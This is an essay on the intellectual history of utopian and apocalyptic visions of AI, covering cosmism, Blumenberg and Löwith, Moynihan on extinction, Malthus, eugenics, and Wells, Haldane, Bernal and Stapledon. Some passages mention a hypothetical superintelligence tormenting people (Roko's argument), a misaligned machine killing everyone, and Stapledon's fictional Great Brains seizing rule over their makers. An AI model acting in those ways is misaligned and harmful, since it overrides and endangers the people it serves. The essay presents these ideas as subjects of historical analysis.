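The anthropologist Beth Singler described existential hope among transhumanists and existential despair on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. At a transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard speakers propose to end suffering by redesigning human minds and bodies. When she suggested that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk about God, they strongly denied it. On LessWrong in 2010, a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to help humanity, might torment simulated copies of people who had known that it could exist and had not worked to create it. Yudkowsky banned the subject and said that the post had psychologically harmed some readers.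 A few members said that the post reminded them of Sunday school.

Singler thinks that anxiety about the present lies behind both the hope and the despair. She also reports that 84 per cent of the LessWrong members who answered a 2016 survey held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without any, so many could have absorbed religious patterns as children. Roko's argument, however, is a poor guide to what most doomers believe. His machine punishes people for failing in a duty, much as God does in some accounts of hell. Yudkowsky and other doomers usually fear a machine that would kill the innocent and the guilty alike because it has no interest in either.

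### Nikolai Fedorov and the two cosmisms

Religion clearly influenced Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian who worked as a librarian in Moscow and died in 1903. He taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He saw Christ's resurrection as an example for people to follow, and he believed that children owed their parents life in return for their own. Since the Earth could not hold so many people, he thought the living and the resurrected would have to settle other planets.

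Fedorov read the prophecies of Revelation as a warning about what would happen if humanity failed to unite in the common task. He understood them in the same way as the biblical story of Jonah, who announces that God will destroy the city of Nineveh, which God then spares because its people repent. In Fedorov's view, what people did with science would decide whether they reached a perfect world or a terrible judgement. He had thus combined utopian hope with apocalyptic fear by the end of the nineteenth century, and had openly drawn both from scripture.

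Later writers called Fedorov and several other Russians cosmists. The best known of the others is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a rocketry pioneer. As a teenager in the 1870s, he studied in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. Fedorov found books for him, but historians dispute whether the two ever talked about space.

The cosmism in Gebru and Torres's acronym is a different and much later doctrine. Its main statement is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who looks forward to superintelligence, mind uploading and the exploration of the universe. He acknowledged the Russians as forerunners, but his doctrine includes neither the Orthodox God nor a duty to raise the dead. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had already used the word differently in *The Artilect War* (2005), where "Cosmists" are people who want to build godlike machines and "Terrans" are those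 who would fight to stop them.

Fedorov turned Christian belief into a technological programme. A historian would have to identify the readers who passed that belief on to show that it reached today's AI researchers through him. The first book-length selection of his work in English appeared in 1990, two years after Moravec published *Mind Children*, so Fedorov is an unlikely source for Moravec.

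### Blumenberg's reply to Löwith

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg attacked Löwith's argument in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). Anyone who calls progress a secular form of salvation has to identify something that passed from the old idea to the new one, and Blumenberg did not think Löwith had done so. In Revelation, God breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas a believer in progress extends into the future a process already under way, such as the slow improvement of astronomy as each generation adds its observations. Blumenberg also doubted that a Church which had come to dread the end could have taught anyone to look forward to it. By about the year 200, according to the theologian Tertullian, Christians were praying for God to delay the end.

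Blumenberg explained the resemblance differently. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole was for. When many of them stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of progress until it seemed to provide an answer. He called this reoccupation, meaning that a new answer had taken the place of the Christian one.

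His idea applies quite well to Kurzweil. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil extends it into a law of accelerating returns that covers human culture, and he ends by predicting that all the matter in the universe will turn into intelligence. Engineers had their own good reasons to notice the trend in chips, but the old religious question may explain why Kurzweil extended it to the universe. A reader who rejects his prediction about the universe would therefore still have to decide whether the forecast about computers is right.

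Blumenberg's contrast between interruption and gradual progress works less well for Kurzweil, who describes the singularity as a rupture in human history. That sounds more like Christ's return than like the patient work of astronomers. Kurzweil would answer that ordinary exponential growth causes the rupture, without any outside intervention. The mechanism he proposes therefore fits Blumenberg's account of progress, though the shape of his story still fits Löwith's.

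### Extinction without a moral order

Thomas Moynihan, a British historian of ideas, thinks the religious argument misunderstands the fear of human extinction. The publisher's summary of his book *X-Risk* denies that this fear is a secular repeat of religious prophecy. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) explains the difference. When the world ends in an ancient myth, the end has a moral meaning, and something of value survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. If humans go extinct, the stars and planets may carry on with nobody left to find any meaning.

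*Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) argues that for most of history people could not form the secular idea of extinction because of the principle of plenitude, the belief that nature never leaves a real possibility unrealised for ever. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that humankind might perish, but he also thought that time would eventually restore whatever was lost. In the seventeenth century, astronomers accepted that whole planets could be destroyed, but many educated people assumed that other planets were inhabited too, so they thought losing one would matter little to the universe.

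Scientists gradually undermined this confidence. In 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the Earth. Five years later the naturalist Georges Buffon used experiments to estimate when the planet would become uninhabitable. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, none of which had reappeared. Moynihan also describes a change in philosophy, which he associates with Immanuel Kant. *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (Moynihan, 2019) argues that people had to accept that the universe contains no justice or value of its own and that human values depend on human care.

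Moynihan's account thus gives the two visions a common source that is not religious. People who recognize that no God or law of nature guarantees the future can hope to make it far better than the present, and can also fear losing it completely.

His distinction holds up well against Geraci and Hughes. In Revelation the catastrophe leads to paradise, but in most arguments about AI it would come instead of paradise, because dead people cannot enjoy abundance. AI stories like Moravec's and Kurzweil's are exceptions. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a period of upheaval has to come before the utopia in these stories, as it does in many religious ones. But Yudkowsky does not expect anything good to follow if a misaligned machine takes over.

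Moynihan's common source, the belief that the future depends on human action, has the weakness of being so general. Millions of people who have never thought about superintelligence hold this belief, and it also lies behind vaccination campaigns and flood defences. It may be necessary for both visions of AI without explaining why anyone holds either. It also fits the fear better than the hope. Kurzweil trusts a law of accelerating returns to bring about the good future, which is closer to believing in providence than to thinking that everything depends on what people do.

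In *Elites Against Extinction*, the literary scholar Tyler Harper (2021) makes a different objection, that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of *X-Risk*, although many British eugenicists worried about extinction. Harper also notes Moynihan's ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom helped found at Oxford. Given those ties, readers may reasonably question a story in which modern research on existential risk completes the work of the Enlightenment, though the ties do not make the history wrong.

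### Condorcet, Godwin, Malthus and Mary Shelley

The 1790s are a good test of these theories because several writers who had read one another argued about how much human life could improve. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his history of human progress in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government. He expected that reason would abolish inequality between nations and that medicine would lengthen life with no fixed limit, though he did not promise immortality.

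Condorcet lends some support to both Löwith and Moynihan. He said that progress would never go backwards, the kind of confidence that Löwith traced to Christianity. But he added the condition that the Earth had to keep its place in the solar system and avoid any great upheaval. That is very close to Moynihan's point, because the hope depends on a planet that nobody has promised to protect. Condorcet also saw that population might one day outgrow the food supply, but he thought the danger was far away and that by then people would know better than to bring children into a life of misery.

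In England, William Godwin went further. His *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) looked forward to a society without government, war or crime. He imagined a plough that could work a field unattended, and he conjectured that the mind might gain so much power over the body that people would stop dying. They would then stop having children, leaving a world of adults. Godwin had been a Calvinist minister before he lost his faith, so Löwith's followers can point to a likely route from religion to his utopia. They would still have to show that his faith supplied the idea of immortality, since he argued for it from the apparent effects of cheerfulness and attention on health.

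Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* as a reply to Godwin and Condorcet, whom he named in its title. He began it after arguing with his father about one of Godwin's essays. He used sheep breeding to argue against the hope of endless life. Breeders in Leicestershire had produced sheep with smaller and smaller heads and legs. Nobody could say exactly where the process would stop, but it would stop well before the heads and legs were as small as a rat's. Likewise, Malthus argued, people might live somewhat longer without any prospect of living for ever.

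Malthus's better-known argument, that population outgrows food, started from Godwin's perfect society. With plenty to eat and no reason to delay having children, people would multiply so fast that within about fifty years hunger would bring back theft, violence and private property. Malthus saw no sign that people were losing interest in sex, so he did not believe they would stop having children.

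Malthus's prediction is a well-documented case of a gloomy forecast that grew out of a hopeful one, but he did not predict extinction. He expected hunger and disease to limit the population, which would survive in misery. In his last chapters, he also argued that God had designed need to rouse human minds from idleness. Malthus used arithmetic to refute a utopia but still believed in a moral order, so he does not fit neatly into Moynihan's account of one idea replacing another.

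Human extinction came into the argument through Godwin's daughter, Mary Shelley, who published *The Last Man* in 1826. The novel is set near the end of the twenty-first century. A war has just finished, and an idealist named Adrian says that one more year of peace would turn the Earth into a paradise, but a plague spreads across the world and kills almost everyone. An astronomer hardly notices because he is busy calculating that the tilt of the Earth's axis will produce a universal spring in a hundred thousand years. A preacher in Paris lies to his followers that God has chosen them to survive. At the end, Lionel Verney is alone in Rome, with animals thriving around him. Moynihan considers the novel the first proper depiction of a human extinction that leaves the rest of nature alive.

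Shelley had read her father's *Political Justice*. She makes both Adrian's hopes and the preacher's prophecy look foolish, so the novel fits Moynihan's distinction between extinction and apocalypse well. But she had other sources. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, a former priest, had published a French novel about the last man in 1805 that included Adam and a Last Judgement, and Lord Byron had described the death of all life in his 1816 poem "Darkness". Shelley had also lost three children and her husband, and in May 1824 she wrote in her journal that she could well describe the last man's feelings, because she felt like the last survivor of her circle. Grief may explain the book's mood just as well as any disagreement with Godwin.

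In *The Last Man*, nobody creates the plague and no machine malfunctions. In the Futures Podcast interview *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan says that people have worried about natural disasters ending humanity since about 1750 but, with rare exceptions, began to worry about causing their own extinction only around 1900.

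## Eugenics as a promise and as a fear

Well before 1900, some Victorians thought that civilised life was spoiling human heredity. Some of them also believed that careful breeding could produce people far better than any who had yet lived. Torres traces both the utopian and the apocalyptic visions of AI to eugenics, the movement that grew out of these beliefs.

### Galton's programme

In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), Galton started from the success of animal breeders and argued that the same methods would work on human minds. His evidence came mostly from biographical dictionaries. In one that listed 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853, he counted 102 family relationships. He anticipated the objection that an eminent man's son gets a better start in life, and tried to answer it by looking at professions he considered open to talent. In law, for example, 13 of 39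 Lord Chancellors had very eminent relatives. But a judge's son who goes into law has a father who can teach and introduce him, so the example did not separate heredity from upbringing nearly as well as Galton thought.

Galton made a grand promise on this basis. If people spent on human improvement a twentieth of what they spent on breeding horses and cattle, he wrote, "what a galaxy of genius might we not create!" He imagined, half in jest, a state that would examine its young men and women, marry the ten best of each to one another in Westminster Abbey, give each couple £5,000 and pay for their children's education.

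The fear is in the same article. Galton thought that civilisation weakened natural selection by saving people who would have died in harsher conditions. Later eugenicists usually blamed the poor for this, but in 1865 Galton mainly blamed inherited money, which allowed the sickly children of rich families to survive and marry. He also complained that rising men of talent put off marriage because a respectable household cost too much. He believed that even the best minds of his day could barely cope with the complexity of modern life.

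Eugenics included a racial doctrine from the start. Galton ranked races as well as individuals. He wrote that "feeble nations" were giving way to nobler ones, and he described Africans and Native Americans with contempt.

Galton explained original sin biologically, suggesting that people feel sinful because their instincts have not caught up with their recent civilisation. He took this feeling as evidence that humanity is rising from a low state and did not fall from a high one. This is a good example of what Blumenberg called reoccupation, because Galton gave a new answer to an old Christian question, though his answer involved no catastrophe and no God to put things right.

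The Popular Science Monthly article *Francis Galton* quotes Galton's 1869 claim that each generation has "enormous power" over the natural gifts of later ones and a duty to use it well. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), he defined eugenics broadly enough to cover anything that helped the "more suitable" races or families to prevail over the less suitable. Later writers distinguished positive eugenics, which encourages people with supposedly good heredity to have more children, from negative eugenics, which discourages or prevents other people from having them.

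Galton's example from 1865 contains both the promise and the fear. He divides a population into two equal castes, A for the gifted and B for everyone else, and lets people marry only within their caste. If each A couple raises about 2⅔ children and each B couple about 1⅓, then after one generation the total population is the same, but B has shrunk from half of it to a third. After two generations, A outnumbers B four to one. Galton therefore wanted the gifted to marry early and the others late, and he expected caste B to vanish eventually. But if the birth rates are reversed, the gifted vanish instead.

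### Degeneration and race suicide

The zoologist Ray Lankester feared decline for a different reason. In *Degeneration* (1880), he pointed out that natural selection can make animals simpler when they adapt to less varied and less demanding conditions, and he called this degeneration. A young barnacle, for example, swims about, but the adult fixes its head to a piece of wood, loses its sight and uses its legs to sweep food towards its mouth. A sea squirt starts as a tadpole with an eye and a primitive backbone and becomes a leathery bag that filters water.

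Lankester thought that animals usually degenerated when food and safety became very easy to get, and that riches had done the same to Rome. He warned that Europeans might be drifting towards becoming "intellectual Barnacles", comfortable, ignorant and superstitious. Unlike most eugenicists, he therefore worried about the easy life that techno-utopians want. His remedy was scientific knowledge, and he did not propose to control who had children. He gave no evidence that comfort was changing anyone's heredity, and barnacles had lost their eyes over a far longer period than Europeans had lived in comfort.

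The usual eugenic argument for decline was about birth rates instead:

1. People differ in ability, and much of the difference is hereditary.
2. Able people tend to rise into the higher social classes.
3. The higher classes have fewer children than the lower ones.
4. Hunger and disease once made up for this by killing more of the less able, but medicine and charity now save them.
5. The average ability of the population will therefore fall with each generation.

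The third step was largely true in Britain and the United States around 1900. The statistician Ronald Fisher complained in an early talk that the "most valuable classes" had a considerably lower birth rate than the general population. According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, this worry dominated his work in the Eugenics Society for more than twenty years, and his "lower classes" included skilled labourers. He wanted to pay family allowances in proportion to the parents' income, so that professional people would lose less by having children. *The science of life*, a popular book from about 1930 by H. G. Wells, his son and Julian Huxley, warned that biological progress would stop if selection did, and proposed eugenics to replace "selection-by-killing".

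In the United States the fear was called "race suicide". The sociologist Edward Ross used the phrase in 1901, and President Theodore Roosevelt made it famous. He told the National Congress of Mothers in 1905 that if families with children had only two each, the nation would be near extinction within two or three generations, and would deserve it. But he expected hardier people to take its place, so he was not predicting the end of humanity. David Starr Jordan, the president of Stanford University, blamed war for the decline because it killed strong young men before they could become fathers, and his belief in eugenics made him a pacifist.

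### What was wrong with the argument

The argument moves too quickly from class to heredity. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed this out in a 1924 essay, which Fairbanks, Kiladi and Radick (2026) discuss in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. Before worrying about who was having more children, he wrote, people had to investigate how far heredity and environment each explained the mental differences between children of different classes. Haldane later generalised the point, arguing that a change of environment can increase, shrink or even reverse a difference between two hereditary types. For example, one variety of wheat may yield more than another on rich soil but less on poor soil.

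Many eugenicists did not wait for the investigation. Cattell (1937), in *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*, predicted that national intelligence would decline because children from large families scored lower on intelligence tests. The book's prefatory remarks raised the question of whether the correlation had another explanation, but said that the question of heredity or environment should not prevent practical measures. This was bad advice, because the right measures depend on the answer. If crowded homes and poor food were lowering the scores, the remedy would be better housing and food.

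Cattell later tested his prediction by comparing ten-year-olds in Leicester in 1949 with those of 1936. The average score had risen slightly, but better schooling and health could have hidden a small hereditary decline. In 2017, geneticists studying Icelanders found that gene variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer over the twentieth century, by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. The eugenicists' reasoning from birth rates was therefore not absurd, but they greatly exaggerated the speed of the decline.

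Negative eugenics was also very slow, at least against recessive conditions, which appear only in people who inherit a harmful gene variant from both parents. If 1 in 100 copies of a gene is the harmful variant, 1 in 10,000 people (1/100 × 1/100) will have the condition, while about 1 in 50 will carry a single copy and be healthy. The people with the condition have only 1 per cent of the harmful copies, so a government that sterilised all of them in every generation would need about 100 generations, or 2,500 years, to make the variant half as common. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Many of his colleagues understood it and supported sterilisation anyway, because they thought slow progress was better than none.

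Most of the traits that eugenicists cared about do not depend on a single gene. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater explained in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948) that intelligence, physique and resistance to disease depend on many hereditary factors, and that these traits matter more to a community than rare hereditary diseases do. American campaigners had relied on studies such as Henry Goddard's *The Kallikak Family* (1912), which treated "feeblemindedness" as a single inherited defect.

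### Sterilisation and killing

Governments acted on the fear much more than on the promise. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. Philip Reilly's *The Surgical Solution* (1991) puts the number of people sterilised under such laws in the United States at more than 60,000. Germany's Nazi government passed its law in 1933, and the historian Gisela Bock estimated that about 400,000 people were sterilised there. A Swedish government commission counted about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975. Not all of these were compulsory, but officials often pressured people to agree, for example by making sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution.

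The Nazis went on to murder people they considered unfit. In 1940 and 1941 they killed about 70,000 hospital and asylum patients in gas chambers, and they later used some of the same staff and methods in the death camps. No government ever seriously tried to produce the many geniuses Galton had imagined.

### Conservatives, socialists and feminists

People with very different politics supported eugenics. Fairbanks and colleagues compare three presidents of Britain's Genetics Society. Fisher, a conservative, supported eugenics throughout his career, Lionel Penrose opposed the movement on scientific grounds, and Haldane, a Marxist, attacked much of it but hoped for some kind of genetic improvement. International Socialism's *From eugenics to scientific racism* also lists the liberals John Maynard Keynes and William Beveridge as supporters. In the United States, according to Science for the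 People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle*, supporters included T. H. Morgan and H. S. Jennings, two of the country's leading biologists, though both later rejected many of the movement's claims. Paul's *The Politics of Heredity* shows that the movement had important left-wing strands.

Some socialists thought that only an equal society could practise eugenics fairly, since nobody could tell who was naturally gifted while some children went hungry. Woodhouse, in *Eugenics and the Left*, finds a version of this point in Caleb Saleeby, a doctor who popularised the terms "positive" and "negative" eugenics. Saleeby supported votes for women and in 1911 argued for a "eugenic feminism". He worried that the women's movement drew able women away from motherhood and left it to others. Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, had made a more generous argument in 1890. He opposed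 any official control of marriage but expected that women who no longer needed a husband's income would refuse bad men, and that the population would improve as a result.

### Florinskii and Soviet eugenics

Eugenics in Russia began independently of Galton, which bears directly on the question of origins. In 1865, the year of Galton's article, an obstetrician named Vasilii Florinskii published *Human Perfection and Degeneration*, a book with both the promise and the fear in its title. Nikolai Krementsov reports in *Science of the Future* that the two men never met and knew nothing of each other's work on the subject. Florinskii blamed degeneration on inequality between the sexes, social classes, religions and ethnic groups. He recommended mixed marriages, whereas Galton wanted the gifted to marry one another. Similar books came out in France in 1863 and in Bavaria in 1868.

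Krementsov concludes that eugenics had several centres of origin. In his view, Florinskii and Galton shared one fundamental idea, that humanity rules its own future through science. Both men had taken much from Darwin, so the case looks like that of Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus. If two strangers could derive the same pair of predictions from Darwin in the same year, a later writer who makes a similar pair did not necessarily get it from Galton.

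Hardly anyone in Russia took notice of Florinskii until the 1920s, when the anthropologist Mikhail Volotskoi republished his book as a model for a socialist eugenics. Several Bolsheviks were interested. Leon Trotsky looked forward to "a higher socio-biological type", and the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovskii proposed artificially inseminating willing women with the sperm of talented men. Volotskoi favoured sterilisation, but most Soviet eugenicists criticised it and never tried to make it law. The movement ended when Stalin's ideologues insisted that social conditions, not biology, made people what they were. Soviet writers later condemned eugenics as racist and imperialist.

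### Reform eugenics and the manifesto of 1939

From the 1930s on, reform eugenicists in Britain and the United States rejected much of the older doctrine about race and class but kept the aim of genetic improvement. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who worked in the Soviet Union for several years, was one of the most ambitious. His *Out of the Night* (Muller, 1936) described a harmful genetic trend that only a co-operative society could reverse. Like Serebrovskii, he wanted people to use the sperm of exceptionally intelligent and public-spirited men, so that choosing a partner would no longer determine whose genes a child had. *Resonance*, another chapter by Krementsov, quotes Muller's May 1936 letter to Stalin: "True eugenics can only be a product of socialism." Stalin was not persuaded, and Muller left the Soviet Union the following year.

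The American reformer Frederick Osborn was more cautious. Time's *Eugenics for Democracy* describes his policy as "freedom of parenthood". Nobody would have to have an unwanted child, and the state would help responsible parents afford the children they wanted. Osborn hoped that good parents would then choose to have larger families, without officials having to decide who the good parents were.

Improving conditions could be compatible with selection. A writer in The Spectator (1937) predicted that better conditions would make people much healthier, but would also show more plainly who could not benefit from them. He thought there might be a class of "unimprovable individuals", so a programme of social reform could still contain the old prejudice about class.

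The most famous statement of reform eugenics is the Geneticists' Manifesto, which came out of the international genetics congress in Edinburgh in 1939. Muller was the main author, and the other signatories included Haldane and Huxley. An American news service had asked how the world's population could improve genetically. The signatories replied that nobody could compare people's hereditary worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities, so social equality had to come first. They also called for an end to race prejudice, economic security for parents, and birth control. They wanted conscious selection for health, intelligence and concern for others only after these changes. They hoped that within a few generations everyone might regard genius as a birthright.

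*Human genetics in troubled times and places* credits the manifesto with freeing human genetics from the "reactionary forces of eugenics and Nazi Germany". The manifesto did reject Nazi ideas about race, but its signatories still shared Galton's fear that natural selection would fail under modern conditions and his hope that deliberate selection would replace it. Muller held both views for the rest of his life. In the early 1960s, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes, he campaigned for a sperm bank stocked by Nobel Prize winners and other eminent scientists, and critics asked who would have the authority to choose the donors.

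### Promise and threat in eugenics and in AI

Eugenicists and people who write about AI both describe a future that could be far better or far worse than the present, and both think human choices will decide which. This resemblance is real but not very specific. An engineer might say the same about a dam, and Condorcet had written about human perfection, and Malthus about human misery, before Galton was born.

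The two groups have quite different fears. Eugenicists feared a gradual inherited decline that they thought was already happening and did not depend on machines. They seldom expected it to end in extinction. Lankester's barnacles are numerous and well fed, and if caste B replaced caste A there would still be plenty of people. Harper is right that some British eugenicists also worried about extinction, but the argument from birth rates does not imply it, because the people eugenicists looked down on would still have descendants.

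Most eugenicists held both the hope and the fear and saw no conflict between them, whereas in AI the two have produced opposing camps. Galton and Muller thought the danger came from doing nothing, so both their hope and their fear were reasons to start selecting. An AI doomer thinks the danger comes from building the machine and wants people to stop. An accelerationist such as Andreessen, who counts the deaths that delay would cause, reasons more like a eugenicist in this one respect.

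Present-day arguments about AI depend little on claims about heredity. The argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone is just as strong or weak if all human differences come from upbringing, and the same is true of the hope that AI will cure cancer. Eugenics is a more plausible ancestor of a narrower belief, that people should take charge of human evolution and turn themselves into something better. Many transhumanists hold that belief, but a person can have great hopes or fears about AI without sharing it.

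## British writers on the far future, 1895 to 1932

Between 1895 and 1932, several British writers took up the idea that people might direct human evolution and imagined its results thousands or millions of years ahead. Most of them read one another, and some were friends. They described both paradises and human extinction, often in the same book, so their work is the best place to look for both visions developing within one group.

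### H. G. Wells

Thomas Henry Huxley, the grandfather of Julian and Aldous, taught Wells biology in the 1880s. In *The Time Machine* (1895), Wells applied the theory of degeneration to human beings. His traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, pretty people who eat fruit and never work. He guesses that their ancestors abolished hunger, disease and danger, and that later generations lost the strength and intelligence they no longer needed. He then finds that the Eloi descend from the leisured class and the Morlocks from the workers. The Morlocks live underground, look after the machines and eat the Eloi. The traveller then travels another thirty million years into the future, to a cold beach under a dying sun, and finds no trace of humanity.

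*A Modern Utopia* (1905) is far more cheerful. One state governs the whole world, machines do most of the drudgery, and a voluntary order of self-disciplined people, the samurai, runs everything. The state pays mothers and leaves people to choose their own partners, but it lets them become parents only if they are healthy, solvent and old enough. It also kills babies born with severe deformities. When Galton lectured on eugenics in London in 1904, Wells had replied that nobody could deliberately breed the best people, and that humanity could be improved only by sterilising the failures.

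Wells's views on race and eugenics changed. In *Anticipations* (1901) he wrote that whole peoples who could not keep up with the modern world would have to die out. *A Modern Utopia* (1905) has a chapter against theories of racial superiority, and by 1940 he was drafting a declaration of human rights that banned sterilisation without consent.

Wells based *The World Set Free* (1914) on a popular book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933. Cheap power makes some people rich and puts millions out of work, and in the 1950s the great powers drop atomic bombs on one another's cities. The surviving leaders then set up a world government, and people live in peace and plenty. Catastrophe comes before the ideal world, as in Revelation, whereas in *The Time Machine* the comfortable world comes first and no better world follows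 the end.

### Haldane's *Daedalus* and Russell's *Icarus*

Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, called Wells a generation behind the times because Wells still thought that physics and chemistry would do most to change the world. Haldane, a biochemist at Cambridge, thought biology would. The book grew out of a paper he read to the Heretics, a society there, in February 1923.

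Haldane's *Daedalus*, usually remembered as a hopeful book, opens with two frightening memories. In the first, from a battle in 1915, the smoke of the explosions looks like the protagonist and the men look like its servants. In the second, three guests at a dance in India watch a new star, and Haldane wonders whether it is a world whose inhabitants blew it up in an experiment with radioactivity. He also asks whether machines might one day replace humans as masters of the planet, an idea he took from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

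Most of the predictions that follow are cheerful. Windmills will supply England's power, and surplus energy will be stored as liquid hydrogen. Factories will make food from coal and nitrogen. Doctors will abolish disease, and death will become like falling asleep.

Haldane's most famous prediction is ectogenesis, the growth of a baby outside the womb. He presents it in a spoof essay by a "rather stupid" undergraduate of the future. In the essay, two scientists produce the first such child in 1951, France is making 60,000 a year by 1968, and eventually fewer than 30 per cent of British children are born of women. Technicians can keep an ovary alive for twenty years and take an egg from it every month, and nine eggs in ten grow into babies, so one woman could have about 216 children. A few chosen parents could supply a whole generation, so selection would act far faster than through sterilisation.

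At an event described in Progress Educational Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus*, the scholar Max Saunders said Haldane thought ectogenesis could liberate women. Haldane writes that separating reproduction from sexual love would make mankind free in a new sense, but he goes on to describe a political freedom, in which voters might choose the character of the next generation. He imagines one candidate promising more musicians and another promising a prehensile tail for everyone's great-grandchildren.

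Haldane's attitude to eugenics was mixed. He ridiculed the "eugenic official", part policeman, part priest and part procurer, who would assign people their partners. He thought the idea was unoriginal and showed ignorance of human nature. But he expected biologists to achieve the eugenicists' goal by other means. His fictional undergraduate claims that civilisation would have collapsed without ectogenesis, because the "less desirable" people were having more children. The undergraduate is a comic figure, so Haldane may not have quite believed this, though he adds that the forecast seems to him neither impossible nor improbable.

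His later writing is clearer. Bell and Taillandier report in *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought, that in 1932 he wanted eugenics only to prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" and to encourage people with exceptional hereditary ability to have children. He accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to justify inequalities of class and race, and he attacked Nazi racial science. But he never denied that peoples might differ mentally.

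Near the end of *Daedalus*, Haldane considers the objection that a human armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He replies that modern weapons have made war so terrible that people are being forced towards a world government, but he is not sure this will work. He writes that nobody can tell whether humanity will survive its new powers, and that the future is hopeful only if people can adjust their morality to them.

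Haldane's book sold very well, with nine American printings by June 1925, and it launched a series of short books about the future called To-day and To-morrow. One of the first was a reply by Russell (1924), *Icarus or The Future of Science*. Russell wrote that he would have liked to agree with Haldane, but that long experience of governments had made him sceptical. He feared that science would be used to increase "the power of dominant groups" rather than to make people happy.

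Russell expected governments to acquire the right to sterilise people. They would use it first to reduce severe mental disability, an aim he approved of, and later decide that anyone who opposed them must be mentally defective. He also expected state doctors to inject the children of the rulers to fit them for command and the children of workers to make them obedient. His only solid hope was that one power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually create an orderly government. He was not certain that this would be better than the collapse of civilisation. In *Marriage and Morals* (1929) he again supported some sterilisation and again warned that officials would abuse it.

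Haldane and Russell largely agreed about what science would make possible, but disagreed about what people in power would do with it. Kurzweil and Joy had a similar disagreement in 2000. But Russell feared other human beings and did not expect a machine to take over. The world he described, with obedient workers under permanent rulers, is closer to a dictatorship with perfect surveillance than to anything Yudkowsky fears.

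### The end of the Earth and the human zoo

Haldane went much further into the future in his essay "The Last Judgment" (1927). By the year five million, people live for three thousand years, illness and pain have disappeared, and everyone is free to enjoy friendship and art. Their use of tidal energy slows the Earth's rotation and eventually draws the Moon so close that it breaks up and destroys all life on the planet. Most people see this coming but are too contented to do anything. A minority settles on Venus and breeds descendants who can live there and who tell the story forty million years from now. These descendants share their thoughts in a single "super-organism" and do not think that an individual matters for his own sake.

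Haldane's "The Last Judgment" takes its title from Christianity but contains no divine judgment. The Moon falls because of the laws of mechanics, which fits Moynihan's idea of extinction without a moral order. The essay is both utopian and apocalyptic, since the technology that powers its utopia destroys the Earth, and other technology saves the human species.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist who knew Haldane at Cambridge, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. He thought eugenicists might in time produce beautiful, healthy and long-lived people, but that this would not change the species. He described altering heredity as Haldane's favourite method, but preferred to rebuild the body. In Bell and Taillandier's account of his scheme, people would begin life in an "ectogenetic factory" and spend 60 to 120 years unmodified, dancing, writing poetry and making love.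 Surgeons would then give them new senses and limbs and replace their remaining organs with artificial parts. Finally, their brains would be connected electrically, and the resulting group mind could go on almost for ever by adding new members as old ones died.

Bernal saw that not everyone would agree to this. Humanity might split into two species, and the modified humans might dominate or exterminate the others. He suggested that the modified humans leave for colonies in hollowed-out asteroids. The Earth might then become a zoo, managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know that anyone was observing or experimenting on them.

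The people in Bernal's zoo are comfortable, but they have permanently lost control of their future. This outcome is techno-apocalyptic for them and techno-utopian for their keepers. Bernal did not treat it as a disaster, because he identified with the keepers. It does not require a machine to malfunction or anyone to make a mistake. His book therefore shows one way the two visions can be the same prediction, which is hopeful or terrible depending on whether the reader cares more about the new beings or the old ones.

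### Stapledon and Aldous Huxley

*Last and First Men* (1930), by the philosopher Olaf Stapledon, covers two billion years and eighteen human species. The first species is our own, and an accident with atomic energy kills all but thirty-five of its last members. The third species decides to create a greater intelligence and grows enormous brains, each housed in a building. These Great Brains come to rule their makers, then nearly exterminate them. The Brains later realise they cannot understand everything without proper bodies, so they design a fifth species, which replaces them and is happier and wiser than any before it. The eighteenth species tries to scatter the seeds of life among the stars before dying on Neptune when the Sun becomes too hot.

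Stapledon's Great Brains are much closer to what AI doomers fear than barnacles or bad heredity are. Their makers wanted a mind cleverer than their own, got one, and could not control it. But the brains are living tissue, and the same kind of project succeeds a few generations later. Stapledon told readers he was writing a myth, not a prophecy. His advanced species routinely select and design their children, but this is a poor guide to the policies he wanted from governments of his own day.

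Bell and Taillandier write that Stapledon drew heavily on Haldane and Bernal. The debt to Haldane is very likely, because in Stapledon's book, as in Haldane's work, the Moon falls towards the Earth and people escape to Venus, a similarity too specific to be a coincidence. The best evidence of Bernal's influence is in a later novel, *Star Maker* (1937), where Stapledon thanked him for the idea of artificial planets.

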